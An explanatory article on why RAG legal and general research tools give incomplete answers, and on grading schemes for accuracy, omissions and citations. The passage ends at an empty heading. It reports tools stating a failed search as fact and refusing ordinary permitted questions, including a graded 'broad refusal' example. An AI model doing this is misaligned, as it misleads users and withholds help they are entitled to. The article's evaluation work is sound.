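# Incomplete Answers in AI Research Tools

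## How research tools answer from retrieved documents

An AI research tool takes a question in ordinary language, finds relevant documents, and writes an answer, usually with citations. Some tools are made for lawyers, doctors, tax advisers or people following the news. Most use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection and a large language model then writes an answer from the results. Without retrieval, a model can draw only on its training, which covers obscure subjects thinly and stops at some date; RAG lets it consult documents as well.

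Retrieval reduces fabrication but doesn't eliminate it, and it brings another problem: a response can contain nothing false and still fail the person who asked, because it declines to answer, covers only part of the question, or gives no source that anyone could check. Very often the cause is that a document in the collection never reached the model. In *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) traced such failures to the steps that produce them. They had built three systems: a tool for reviewing research papers, a tutor for university students, and a biomedical question-answerer that they tested on 1,000 questions. The language models of that period are long obsolete, but the steps are still in use, and the seven failure points remain a decent guide to where these systems fail.

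### The path of one question

Suppose a worker in Florida takes medical leave, loses her job soon afterwards, and sues under the Family and Medical Leave Act, the US statute that protects such leave. Her lawyer asks a research tool how strong a link she must prove between the leave and the firing. Federal district courts, the trial courts, in Florida must follow the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The controlling case from that court was *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.*, according to *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, who put the issue to a commercial tool that spring. *Lapham* applied a "but-for" standard, meaning that the employer would not have acted but for the leave. Some older district court rulings had required less, for instance that the leave was one motivating factor. A good answer therefore has to include *Lapham* and give it priority over those rulings.

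The first possible failure is that the collection doesn't contain the case. Barnett and colleagues call this "missing content", and nothing later in the process can repair it. For example, the journal version of *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that searched only practice articles by the company's own lawyers. It found that 62% of the tool's responses either gave no relevant answer or gave one without citations. The figure was 18% for Lexis+ AI and 25% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which both searched case law. The researchers attribute the difference to the collection. They are probably right, although they could not inspect the rest of the systems.

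A search can also miss a fact when the document containing it is in the collection. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, or chunks, and stores each one with an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. A cut can separate a passage from the words that identify its subject. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer list of sixteen error types and includes an example from the researchers' own system. They asked it why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, and the search missed the passage with the answer because that passage referred to "the country" and never named the Philippines. A search could likewise miss a passage of *Lapham* that states the test but refers to the statute only as "the Act".

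When the lawyer's question arrives, the tool turns it into an embedding too and fetches the closest passages. (Some tools match keywords instead, or do both.) The tool ranks every passage but passes on only the top few. *Lapham* might come thirtieth, behind district court opinions that repeat the words of the question more often. Barnett and colleagues call this failure point "missed the top ranked documents", and it is common. For *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate research questions from Canadian court decisions, and had law students and a paralegal answer the 532 in the final set. The best of 46 search set-ups put about 46% of the cases behind those answers in its first ten results.

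That figure is too harsh in one respect, because the benchmark scored any other relevant case as a miss. When experts re-read the results for 30 of the questions, they found relevant cases among the supposed misses. But the share of relevant cases found still fell for most set-ups, because the list of relevant cases had also grown.

Many tools then use a second model to reorder the search results, and discard whatever falls below a cut-off. The search can therefore find the right passage without it reaching the model that writes the answer ("not in context", in the 2024 list). Leung and colleagues give an example from court judgments, in which a tool was asked which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, had the longer sentence. The search found both sentences, but the reordering step dropped Price's. The tool answered that Torres's was longer, at four years, and added that the context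 did not mention Price's, which was actually eight years. The remark about the context was true, and a careful reader might have caught the problem from it.

Next, the model drafts an answer, and Barnett and colleagues describe two ways it can lose information in doing so. "Not extracted" means the answer was in the passages but the model failed to pull it out, typically because there was too much noise or contradiction around it. "Incomplete" means the draft is correct but leaves out information the passages contained. They give the example of asking for the key points of three documents at once, and advise asking about each document separately. The remaining two failure points, wrong format and wrong level of detail, have more to do with how well the answer suits the user than with lost evidence.

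Lexis+ AI's response to the medical-leave question seems to have failed at the drafting stage. It cited *Lapham*, so its search had evidently found the case. But it stated that the Eleventh Circuit "has not definitively ruled" on the standard, and it set *Lapham* beside district court rulings from 2019 and 2020 as though the courts disagreed. Magesh and colleagues counted this as a hallucination.

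Some tools attach or check citations as a last step, which can make an answer worse. Magesh and colleagues found numerous Westlaw responses that made a claim based on an overruled or reversed case without citing that case. They guess that the tool adds citations after drafting and suppresses any case that Westlaw's own flagging system marks as no longer good law. If so, the check left the claim in place but removed the one clue a lawyer would have had that it was unsafe.

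Most errors seem to begin before the model starts writing. Leung and colleagues ran 3,108 English questions on finance, law and medicine through a typical pipeline and got 832 wrong answers. An automatic classifier attributed 239 of these to cutting documents into passages, 262 to search, 59 to reordering and 272 to the writing model, so about two thirds began before the writing stage. The classifier agreed with human annotators about the stage only 58% of the time, but the annotators attributed an even larger share to the earlier stages, about three quarters (284 of the 377 errors they confirmed). The proportions depend heavily on the collection. On a second set of questions, where people had prepared the passages by hand, cutting caused no errors.

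The team then changed how the system split documents and let it send more passages to the model, and the total fell to 534. But the classifier's count of invented content rose from 34 to 53, and its count of answers missing critical details rose from 17 to 26. These numbers are small and the classifier is not very reliable, but they fit the general experience that a model given more text can overlook more of it.

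Perfect search would not solve every problem. Zhao and colleagues compared answers written from the experts' own cases with answers written from whatever the tool had found. The expert's answer supported 58% to 63% of the claims in the first group and 42% to 49% in the second, so weak retrieval lowered the share by about 15 points. Part of the remaining shortfall comes from padding, since the models wrote long answers full of detail that the experts had not thought worth including.

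### One gap, four endings

Suppose the search misses *Lapham*. What the lawyer reads next could take any of these forms (the responses are illustrations):

| Ending | What the lawyer might read | Can she see the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The tool found no authority on this point. | Yes |
| Partial answer | District courts in the circuit have accepted a motivating-factor test, with real cases cited. | No, unless she already knows of *Lapham* |
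| Uncited claim | She must prove but-for causation. No case follows, because the model recalled the rule from its training. | Yes, if she looks for the citation |
| Invented claim | The Eleventh Circuit has adopted the motivating-factor test, with a citation to a case that did no such thing. | No, until she opens the case |

The partial answer is the hardest of the four to notice, because everything in it is true and every citation holds up. Magesh and colleagues would label it accurate, since their scheme treats a partly responsive answer as correct. Sometimes the question makes the omission obvious, as when Leung and colleagues asked for the sentences of two named defendants and got only one defendant's sentence. But a lawyer who asks for "the standard" can't tell from the question how many parts the answer should have.

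A research tool can also present a gap in its search results as a fact about the world. Leung and colleagues asked a tool how much a company had raised in December 2018. The retrieved passages contained nothing about fundraising that month, but the tool replied that the company had raised no funds. Similarly, a legal research tool might state that "no court has ruled on this" when its search only failed to find a ruling. The two statements sound similar, and a lawyer might well rely on the first when advising a client.

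The outcome depends partly on the model and partly on what the search returned in place of the missing document. *Legal-DC* (2026), another test of legal RAG systems, describes models writing fluent answers from irrelevant passages when the relevant ones were absent. In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) measured a similar effect by changing only the search and keeping the model fixed. On 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, 3% of GPT-5.2's answers went beyond the supplied passages with the best search model and 18% did so with the worst. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 4% and 8%. Butler and Butler work for Isaacus, which makes the top-ranked search model, so there is some reason to doubt the ranking. The link between bad search and unsupported answers is easier to believe, though its strength varies by model.

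Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), who don't sell a competing product, paired two search methods with four models in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the pairing and the body of law. On French-language civil law, switching from keyword search to embeddings raised GPT-5's rate from 8% to 22% but cut the rate for Mixtral, an older open model, from 41% to 14%. A buyer therefore can't infer much about a tool's accuracy from which model it uses.

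A research tool may refuse a question because it lacks evidence, or because its model was trained to decline requests that look dangerous, such as a request for help with building a weapon. Adding the right case to the collection should resolve a refusal for lack of evidence, but it should not change a safety refusal, which depends on what the user asked for. In law the two can be hard to tell apart from outside, because criminal lawyers routinely ask about violence, drugs and sexual offences, and a bare "I cannot answer that question" fits either explanation. The tester can paste the relevant passage into the question and ask again. If the tool then answers, it probably refused the first time for lack of evidence.

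### Why law is hard to search

Search software ranks passages by how closely their text resembles the question, or by a learned estimate of relevance that still relies mainly on the text. But a ruling's legal authority depends partly on which court issued it. An appeals court's decisions bind the district courts beneath it even when their wording differs from the query, and a ruling from the wrong state may match the query perfectly but have no authority. Magesh and colleagues add that even the right text from the right court may not apply if the case fails to meet some special condition.

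Retrieval is less reliable when the answer depends on a date. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, de Martim (2026) points out that similarity between texts cannot show whether a rule is in force on a given day, because that depends on whether an official act put it in force and whether a later act removed it. Amending statutes usually state only the new wording, so anyone who wants the law as it stood five years ago has to apply the amendments in order. A court can also change what a constitutional clause means without any change to its wording. The argument is theoretical and does not compare actual systems, but it explains why a tool can cite a genuine document and still present outdated law.

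Cutting documents into passages is also riskier in law than elsewhere. For example, de Martim cites an item in Article 150 of the Brazilian constitution that names religious entities and temples. The item has no legal effect by itself because the prohibition comes from the article's opening clause and the items in between, which may well be in a different passage. Questions with several conditions pose a related problem, and *Legal-DC* found retrieval that satisfied some of the conditions and missed the others.

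Retrieval can also fail when documents share boilerplate. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) searched a pool of 362 documents for passages from particular non-disclosure agreements, and more than 95% of what the search returned came from the wrong document. This is close to a worst case, because such agreements are nearly identical apart from names, dates and a few terms. Adding a short summary of the parent document to every passage reduced the mismatches a good deal, but the rate for these agreements remained high.

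Sometimes choosing what to search for requires legal reasoning. When Magesh and colleagues asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful-death suit after a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. A law student would have seen that the question was about negligence and searched for material on that.

Some legal questions have no settled answer, because courts disagree or because nobody has yet litigated the point. A response to such a question is complete if it describes the disagreement and cites both sides. Lexis+ AI gave this kind of response to the Florida worker's question, but it was wrong there because the law was settled. The two kinds of response look the same on the screen, so whoever writes a test question has to establish beforehand whether the law on it was settled on the day of the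 test.

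## Deciding whether a response is accurate, incomplete or hallucinated

Even when a tester knows the right answer, classifying a response can be hard, because the response can be right about the law and wrong about the source. Magesh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Stanford University, published the most detailed procedure for legal tools. They labelled every response accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, and printed their grading instructions in an appendix that anyone can reuse.

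The researchers assembled 202 legal questions and registered them publicly on March 22, 2024, before running all but one of them, so they could not choose questions based on how the tools performed. Over the next month they put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and, for comparison, GPT-4 with no document search. They tested Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May. Those versions are long out of date, but the grading instructions remain much more useful than the results because they don't depend on the model.

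That made 808 responses, all of which people graded by hand. One of three graders labelled each response. A fourth then labelled a random sample of 48, working only from the written instructions, without seeing the earlier labels or talking to the other graders. This grader reached the same final label 85.4% of the time, or on 41 of the 48. Two people will sometimes agree by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

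$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The study's kappa was 0.77, which implies a $p_e$ of roughly 0.37.

So the written instructions work reasonably well on their own. But the graders disagreed on about one response in seven, and with a sample of 48, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 73% to 93%. A gap of a few percentage points between two tools might therefore come from who did the grading.

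### Labelling a response step by step

The appendix turns into a procedure of four steps:

1. Check every factual statement in the response. If any of them is false, the response is *incorrect*, the combined label is hallucinated, and grading stops.
2. If nothing is false, decide how well the response answers the question. It can be *correct*, *partially correct*, *irrelevant or unhelpful*, or a *stock refusal*. An irrelevant response or a stock refusal is incomplete, and grading stops.
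3. For a correct or partially correct response, list the legal propositions that are material, meaning relevant and non-trivial, and open the source cited for each. The response is *grounded* if an applicable source supports every one of them, *ungrounded* if any lacks a citation, *misgrounded* if a cited source does not support its claim or does not apply, and *fabricated* if a cited source does not exist. A response that is both ungrounded and misgrounded gets the worse label, misgrounded.
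4. Combine the two judgements. Correct and grounded makes an accurate response, correct but ungrounded makes an incomplete one, and a misgrounded or fabricated citation makes a hallucinated one.

The table applies these steps to the question "Does the Constitution protect a right to same-sex marriage?" Five of the responses come from Magesh and colleagues. The ones about *Loving*, the ratification date and the non-existent case were added as illustrations.

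| Response | Correctness | Groundedness | Combined label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| The Supreme Court has recognised marriage as a fundamental right, citing *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) | Partially correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| The tool cannot answer; please try a different question | Stock refusal | Not judged | Incomplete |
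| The Fourteenth Amendment took effect in 1868 | Irrelevant | Not judged | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), a case about police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, citing a case that does not exist | Correct | Fabricated | Hallucinated |
| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Not judged | Hallucinated |

One citation can support several claims. A response that says the Constitution protects both interracial and same-sex marriage and cites only *Obergefell* is grounded, because that opinion also discusses *Loving*, the interracial marriage case. If the first claim were about unlawfully obtained evidence instead, *Obergefell* wouldn't support it and the response would be ungrounded. Indirect support is enough, so a tool may cite a document that cites the right authority.

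"Grounded" has a weaker meaning in computer science, where it usually describes an answer that follows the documents the search returned, even if they were the wrong ones. A faithful summary of a case from the wrong state is grounded in that sense but misgrounded under the Stanford scheme. A tester who sees a groundedness score in a vendor's materials should find out which meaning the vendor is using.

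The meaning of "hallucination" varies in the same way. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Magesh and colleagues point out that this could be true only if the term means that the linked document exists. By that standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be hallucination-free, even when the case was irrelevant to the question.

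### Where the labels are hard to apply

"Incomplete" is probably the most misleading of the three labels, because it doesn't cover partial answers. The graders recorded these separately, but the researchers counted them as correct in the final analysis, which raises a tool's accuracy rate. A tester can avoid this by reporting partial and correct answers separately.

She will also need a clearer distinction between partially correct and irrelevant responses. The appendix defines a partially correct response as one that leaves out something relevant or "does not address the substance of the question", and an irrelevant one as "not answering the question that is asked". Those two phrases are hard to tell apart, yet a response with a good citation counts as accurate if it is partially correct and as incomplete if it is irrelevant.

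The appendix's examples help a little. If the question is whether California police have to tell drivers why they stopped them, a general yes that doesn't mention the California statute is partially correct, and a remark about warrants for entering a home is irrelevant. But many responses fall in between. The *Loving* response in the table, for example, states a premise of the right answer but doesn't address same-sex couples. A strict grader could call it irrelevant, which would move it from accurate to incomplete. One workable rule is to call a response partially correct only if it answers part of the question.

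Graders treat factual errors much more strictly than omissions. They mark a response incorrect if it contains any false statement, "whether material to the response or not", so an answer that gets the law right but misstates the year of a case gets the same label as one that invents a statute. This spares graders from arguing about which errors matter.

The disadvantage is that longer answers are more likely to be graded as hallucinated. If each statement has an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer with ten statements has an 18% chance of containing at least one false statement ($1 - 0.98^{10}$), and an answer with twenty has a 33% chance. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and Magesh and colleagues list length among the reasons for Westlaw's higher hallucination rate. Penalizing length is partly fair, because a longer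 answer gives a lawyer more chances to be misled, but the grade doesn't show whether the individual statements are less reliable. Das and colleagues address this by grading individual claims as well as whole answers, and by recording how serious each hallucination is. A simpler fix is to add a column recording whether the false statement was material.

For ten of the study's 202 questions, an omission counts as a hallucination. These questions asked for a case citation in the format of *The Bluebook*, the standard US guide to legal citation. The graders marked a citation incorrect if it lacked the year or the court, even when everything in it was true. Ten questions can't change the totals much, but the exception matters to anyone reusing them.

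Questions with a false premise need a separate rule. One of the 22 such questions in the study asked for a case establishing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels. No such case exists, so a response that reports finding nothing is more or less right and counts as correct, while a stock refusal still counts as a refusal. This distinction can be hard to apply, since the appendix's examples of the two are almost identical. "I cannot find any information on this topic" is correct, and "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" is a refusal.

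A company may well write one refusal message for all questions. The label then depends on the company's wording rather than on what the search found. This could matter a lot for a cautious tool. Ask Practical Law AI's responses to 20 of the 22 false-premise questions were incomplete, mostly because it refused to answer. Those refusals would have counted as correct if the tool had reported that its search found nothing.

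The rule is also generous to a poor search. For ten of the questions, the researchers took the holding of a real case and asked for a case that held the opposite. Authority against the premise existed, so a tool that found nothing had missed it, but it earns the same label as a tool that corrected the user and cited the real case. It would be better to record "found nothing" and "corrected the premise" separately. (The appendix also requires a groundedness label for every correct response, and a report of an empty search contains no legal claim to support. Treating it as grounded seems the only sensible reading.)

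Overruled law causes the most difficulty, because the citations can look good. In a trial run before the main study, a user asked Lexis+ AI about the constitutional test for abortion restrictions. It gave the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It linked to a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which was real, had not been overturned, and merely described the old standard. A reviewer who checked only the status of the cited case would have accepted this answer, and only someone who knew the current law or looked it up would have labelled it incorrect.

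The problem is worse when there's no citation at all. The researchers rank a missing citation as a milder fault than a wrong one, reasoning that an uncited response makes no false assertion. That is reasonable if the grader has confirmed that the claim is true. But they also asked Westlaw's tool about the equity clean-up doctrine, under which a court hearing a claim for an equitable remedy, such as an injunction, may also decide the related legal claims. The tool stated the rule and cited it properly. It then added an uncited exception for cases where a party fails to prove the facts that gave the court its equity jurisdiction. The exception's wording came from a 2003 Missouri appeals court decision that appeared only in the list of search results below the answer. The Missouri Supreme Court had overruled that decision on this point in 2004.

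A grader who traces the sentence to its source will find that the response is incorrect and therefore label it hallucinated, but one who doesn't will see a plausible exception without a citation and label the response incomplete. The label depends on how thoroughly she checks, and the missing citation makes checking harder. It is sensible to instruct graders not to count an uncited claim as correct until they have found current authority for it themselves, especially when the tool may suppress citations to overruled cases.

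### How two general benchmarks label the same responses

Tests outside law also tend to use three labels, but these are simpler and not equivalent to those used in legal tests. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 short questions that each have a single indisputable answer. A response is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, and "not attempted" if it neither contains the whole answer nor contradicts it.

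The other widely used set of labels comes from *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which tests retrieval systems on 4,409 questions about finance, sports, music, films and general topics. Human graders labelled each answer "perfect", "acceptable", "missing" or "incorrect". An "acceptable" answer is a useful one with minor errors that do not make it less useful. The automatic version of the test combines "perfect" and "acceptable" into one label, "accurate".

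| Response | Magesh and colleagues | Wei and colleagues (SimpleQA) | Yang and colleagues (CRAG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no source | Incomplete | Correct | Accurate |
| True and cited, but covers only part of the question | Accurate | Not attempted | No explicit rule |
| Right answer with a harmless false detail | Hallucinated | Correct, unless the detail contradicts the reference answer | Accurate |
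| True but beside the point | Incomplete | Not attempted | Incorrect |
| A request to clarify the question | No explicit rule, probably incomplete | Not attempted | Missing |
| "I can't find anything", on a false-premise question | Accurate | No such questions | Missing |

Neither general scheme includes citations in its labels. This is fine for trivia but a serious gap for professional research, where the user often needs the source as much as the answer. Comparing a short response with a reference answer is fairly easy to automate. Wei and colleagues used a language model for the grading and disagreed with two of the 300 decisions they checked themselves. But Magesh and colleagues thought automatic grading unsuitable for their questions, because deciding whether a source supports a claim requires legal judgement about the source's weight and current status.

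How a test treats harmless errors can change a tool's results considerably. When Yang and colleagues graded five commercial systems by hand, between 9% and 13% of responses were acceptable. For Microsoft's Copilot Pro, 17.9% were hallucinated and 11.7% acceptable. If all of the acceptable responses contained some small false statement, its hallucination rate would be near 30% under the Stanford rule. The CRAG rate is stricter in another way, since it includes true answers that miss the question. Hallucination rates from the Stanford and CRAG tests are therefore not directly comparable.

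Studies label partial answers even less consistently. Suppose a question asks for a month and a year, and the response gives only the correct year. Under SimpleQA's definitions this is not attempted, the same label as "I don't know". But when Wei and colleagues had a person answer 1,000 of their questions as a check on quality, they counted seven such partial answers as wrong. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving context into a model's own parameters, reuses the SimpleQA labels but tells the grader to mark an incomplete answer incorrect. A partial answer may therefore be correct at Stanford, not attempted under the original SimpleQA definitions and incorrect in *Cortex*, so a reader has to find the grading instructions to know what a label means.

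The schemes also treat hedged errors differently. One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. SimpleQA still grades a response as incorrect if it names him but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too. The annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, classed a wrong answer as an ordinary error rather than a hallucination if it came with a clear sign of uncertainty.

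The Stanford appendix has no rule for hedging. In legal research, it seems safer to grade a hedged answer as strictly as an unhedged one, because tools can attach a caution to everything and lawyers soon stop reading it. But a tester who wants to reward honest doubt could record hedges in a separate column.

The *Halluscoring* annotators reached kappas of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.77 for the Stanford graders, but they had an easier task. They compared responses with verified answers and prepared evidence, while the Stanford graders had to judge whether a court opinion supported a claim and was still good law. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that the *Halluscoring* scheme is better.

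Testers can avoid much of the trouble by recording separate judgements instead of combining them in one word. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), annotators first separated refusals from attempted answers. They then gave each attempted answer three independent labels, for whether the retrieved text supported it, whether it was correct, and whether it was complete. A true but partial answer is therefore labelled correct and incomplete, a distinction the Stanford totals don't show. Like the computer-science approach, the support label compares an answer only with the retrieved text, so an answer that faithfully follows the wrong law can still count as supported. The correctness label should catch most of these answers.

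### Grading each claim against its authority

Sometimes a direct answer is the wrong response to a legal question, and none of the schemes so far handles that well. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose grading claims by whether they have legal warrant. A claim has warrant if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the user's court and circumstances, is current on the relevant date, and has the legal status that the tool gives it. A tool that presents a dissent as binding law, for instance, fails the last condition. Graders check only claims that could change what the user does if they turned out to be false. They separately judge whether the tool chose the right kind of response.

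Their main example is a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether she has 30 days to appeal. The ordinary limit is 30 days, but the rules allow 60 when a federal agency is a party. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three responses to show how the grading would work:

- **A default answer:** Yes, with a citation to the 30-day provision. The provision is real and on topic, so a check that citations exist and are relevant would pass it. The claim lacks warrant because the provision doesn't apply to a case against an agency. The error could cost her the appeal if she asks on day 40 and gives up.
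- **A broad refusal:** The tool can't give legal advice, federal rules govern appeal deadlines, and she should consult a lawyer. The background statement is fine, but the response fails because the tool could have given her a supported answer.
- **A narrowed answer:** The tool gives both limits, explains that the Department is a federal agency, and tells her to confirm the parties and compute the exact date. This passes.

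Graders using the Stanford scheme would probably label these three responses hallucinated, incomplete and accurate, so considering warrant mostly helps explain what went wrong here. The same default answer would have been right if her opponent had been a private company, so graders have to record the facts along with the response.

The two approaches lead to different judgments on another of their questions, in which a tenant says the landlord won't repair the heating and asks how many days they have to file a claim. The deadline depends on where the tenant lives, among other things. For Taranukhin and Shwartz, the right response offers the general steps, asks for the location and the date the tenant gave notice, and states no deadline until it has both. The Stanford scheme cannot credit a response for asking the user these questions, and a CRAG grader might well label the response "missing".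 Tuning a tool to do well on either test would therefore do little to encourage it to ask.

They list six acts that a good response may combine: answer, narrow, ask, warn, abstain and correct a false premise. A response narrows when it gives the part of the answer that authority supports and states the condition on which that part depends. It abstains when it declines to give an unsupported conclusion, though it can still help with the rest of the question. One of their questions asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, although she joined the majority. A response passes only if it corrects that mistake, so one that asks for the case citation instead fails.

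They deal with trivial errors by weighting claims according to the harm a mistake could do:

$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{\text{total weight of the unsupported claims}}{\text{total weight of all the consequential claims}}$$

"Unsupported" here includes claims that are too broad or that rest on law from the wrong jurisdiction. Suppose a response contains one deadline with an invented weight of 5 and five background statements with invented weights of 1 each. If only the deadline is wrong, the error is 5/10, or 50%. If only one background statement is wrong, the error is 10%. The Stanford scheme would label both responses hallucinated. The weights are a matter of judgement, and Taranukhin and Shwartz want people with legal training to help set them before the test and to report how far the results depend on them.

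The evidence for this is thin so far. Taranukhin and Shwartz's pilot used six questions with three handwritten responses each, from which they drew 42 pairs of a claim and an authority. All six narrowed answers and one of the default answers counted as the right kind of response, but none of the refusals did. This is to be expected, since the people who devised the categories also wrote the responses to illustrate them. The pilot shows that a grader can apply the labels, but not how often real tools fail in these ways or whether two graders would agree. Taranukhin and Shwartz acknowledge this, and say their case would weaken if grading for warrant rarely changed the outcome of a test.

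The grading procedure takes an estimated 125 to 250 hours of expert time for 250 questions, or half an hour to an hour per question, and hard questions may take longer. It also lets a grader link a claim to an authority that the response relies on only implicitly, so a true but uncited claim might pass. A lawyer who needs something to cite would want graders to use the Stanford label "ungrounded" as well.

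A tester with a small budget can still use the list of acts, the cheapest part of the proposal. Before running each question, she writes down whether a good response would answer it, narrow it, ask for a missing fact, warn, abstain or correct the premise. She then grades the response against that note and also applies the Stanford labels.

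## Grading omissions and missing citations within an answer

To grade completeness separately from correctness, a tester needs a standard for what a complete answer contains. Experts usually list the points a complete answer should include and mark the essential ones. Graders then score each answer by the share of listed points it contains.

The method dates from 2003, when the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used it for open-ended questions. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, adapted it for RAG systems. Each point is a fact small enough for a grader to say whether an answer contains it. A point is "vital" if a good answer must include it and "okay" if it is worthwhile but not essential. Graders go by meaning, so an answer can contain a point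 without sharing any words with it. They mark each point as fully present, partly present or absent. The main score counts only the vital points and gives no credit for partial matches:

$$\text{vital recall} = \frac{\text{vital points fully present in the answer}}{\text{all vital points on the list}}$$

This score does not measure errors. An answer that contains every vital point and an invented case still scores 1, so a tester should use the score alongside the labels for false and unsupported claims.

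### Points and citations in one example

Missing citations need their own measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that are supported by their citations, and citation precision is the share of its citations that support the claims they are attached to. Both were in use by 2023, when the ALCE benchmark applied them to text that language models wrote with citations.

Suppose a lawyer asks when an employee can take leave for her own illness under the Family and Medical Leave Act, and the experts list five points:

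- She must have worked for the employer for at least 12 months.
- She must have worked at least 1,250 hours in the past 12 months.
- The employer must have at least 50 employees within 75 miles of her worksite.
- She must have a serious health condition that leaves her unable to do her job.
- The leave can last up to 12 weeks in a 12-month period.

A hypothetical tool correctly states the 12 months, the 1,250 hours and the 12 weeks, and properly cites the statute for two of them. Its point recall is 3/5 and its citation recall is 2/3. Under the Stanford rubric, the response is "incomplete" because one material claim has no citation. If the tool adds that citation, the label changes to "accurate", although the response still omits the size of the employer and the seriousness of the illness. The response could easily mislead a lawyer whose client works for a company of 20 people.

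| Response | Point recall | Citation recall | Citation precision | Stanford label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three points, two cited | 3/5 | 2/3 | 2/2 | Incomplete |
| Three points, all cited | 3/5 | 3/3 | 3/3 | Accurate |
| Three points, one with a citation that doesn't support it | 3/5 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Hallucinated |
| Five points, none cited | 5/5 | 0/5 | Undefined | Incomplete |

The response with three cited points gets a better Stanford label than the one with all five points and no citations. That makes sense if the lawyer mainly needs something to cite, but not if she wants to know whether her client qualifies. Marking points as vital also changes the result. If the experts treat the four conditions as vital and the length of the leave as merely useful, the tool's vital recall is 2/4.

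A tool can get high citation precision by citing only its safest claims, so testers should report recall as well. TREC's graders use weighted versions of both measures, in which a citation that supports only part of a sentence gets half credit. If an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one sentence with no citation, its weighted precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and its weighted recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5.

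### Results from the TREC track

TREC's retrieval-augmented generation track applies these measures to dozens of systems. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 round, in which teams received 105 requests of a few sentences each. One asked how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, business, equipment and training. The systems had to write cited answers of at most 400 words from a fixed collection of web documents. Language models drafted the required points from relevant documents, and NIST's assessors edited them. For 20 systems and 22 of the requests, the assessors also matched the points to the answers by hand.

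The best system had a vital recall of 0.39, so its answers fully included about two in five of the vital points on average. This is better than it sounds, because the requests were very broad, the answers were short, and partial matches received no credit. The organizers also measured the share of each request's parts for which an answer fully included at least one point, and the same system scored 0.70.

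Good citations did not guarantee a complete answer. The system with the best citations scored 0.84 for both citation recall and citation precision, but only 0.06 for vital recall. Its name was "no-llm-refined", so it may have copied sentences from its sources, which would make them easy to cite correctly. The system with the best vital recall scored only 0.36 on both citation measures. (The assessors checked citations on 17 requests, and only the first citation for each sentence.)

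Matching points by hand is slow, so the track also has a language model do it. The model receives an answer and a batch of points and labels each point as fully supported, partly supported or not supported. Pradeep and colleagues tested how well this works on 45 sets of answers that teams submitted to the 2024 round. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

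| What the model did | Compared with | Tau for overall scores | Average tau within one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the points and matched them | Points edited and matched by people | 0.887 | 0.490 |
| Only matched the points | The same points, matched by people | Also high | 0.662 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.887 means the two methods agreed on the order of about 94% of pairs of systems, a tau of 0.490 means about 75%, and 0.662 means about 83%. Automated grading is therefore good enough to rank tools over many questions, but it isn't reliable for finding what went wrong in a single answer. If a tester has only a little expert time, it seems best used on the list of points. Assessors took about an hour per question to edit a model's draft of the list, and about two and a half hours to write the points themselves.

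Automated matching can also raise or lower every system's scores. In 2024, the matching model was stricter than the assessors, marking 27% of points as fully present where they marked 36% of the same points. In 2025, the track used a newer model, and all 20 of the hand-graded systems scored higher with automated matching. Their average vital recall was about 0.34 with automated matching and about 0.25 with hand grading. So a machine-graded score from one test shouldn't be compared with a hand-graded score from another, and a tester who changes the grading model needs to check it against human grading again.

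### How much legal answers leave out

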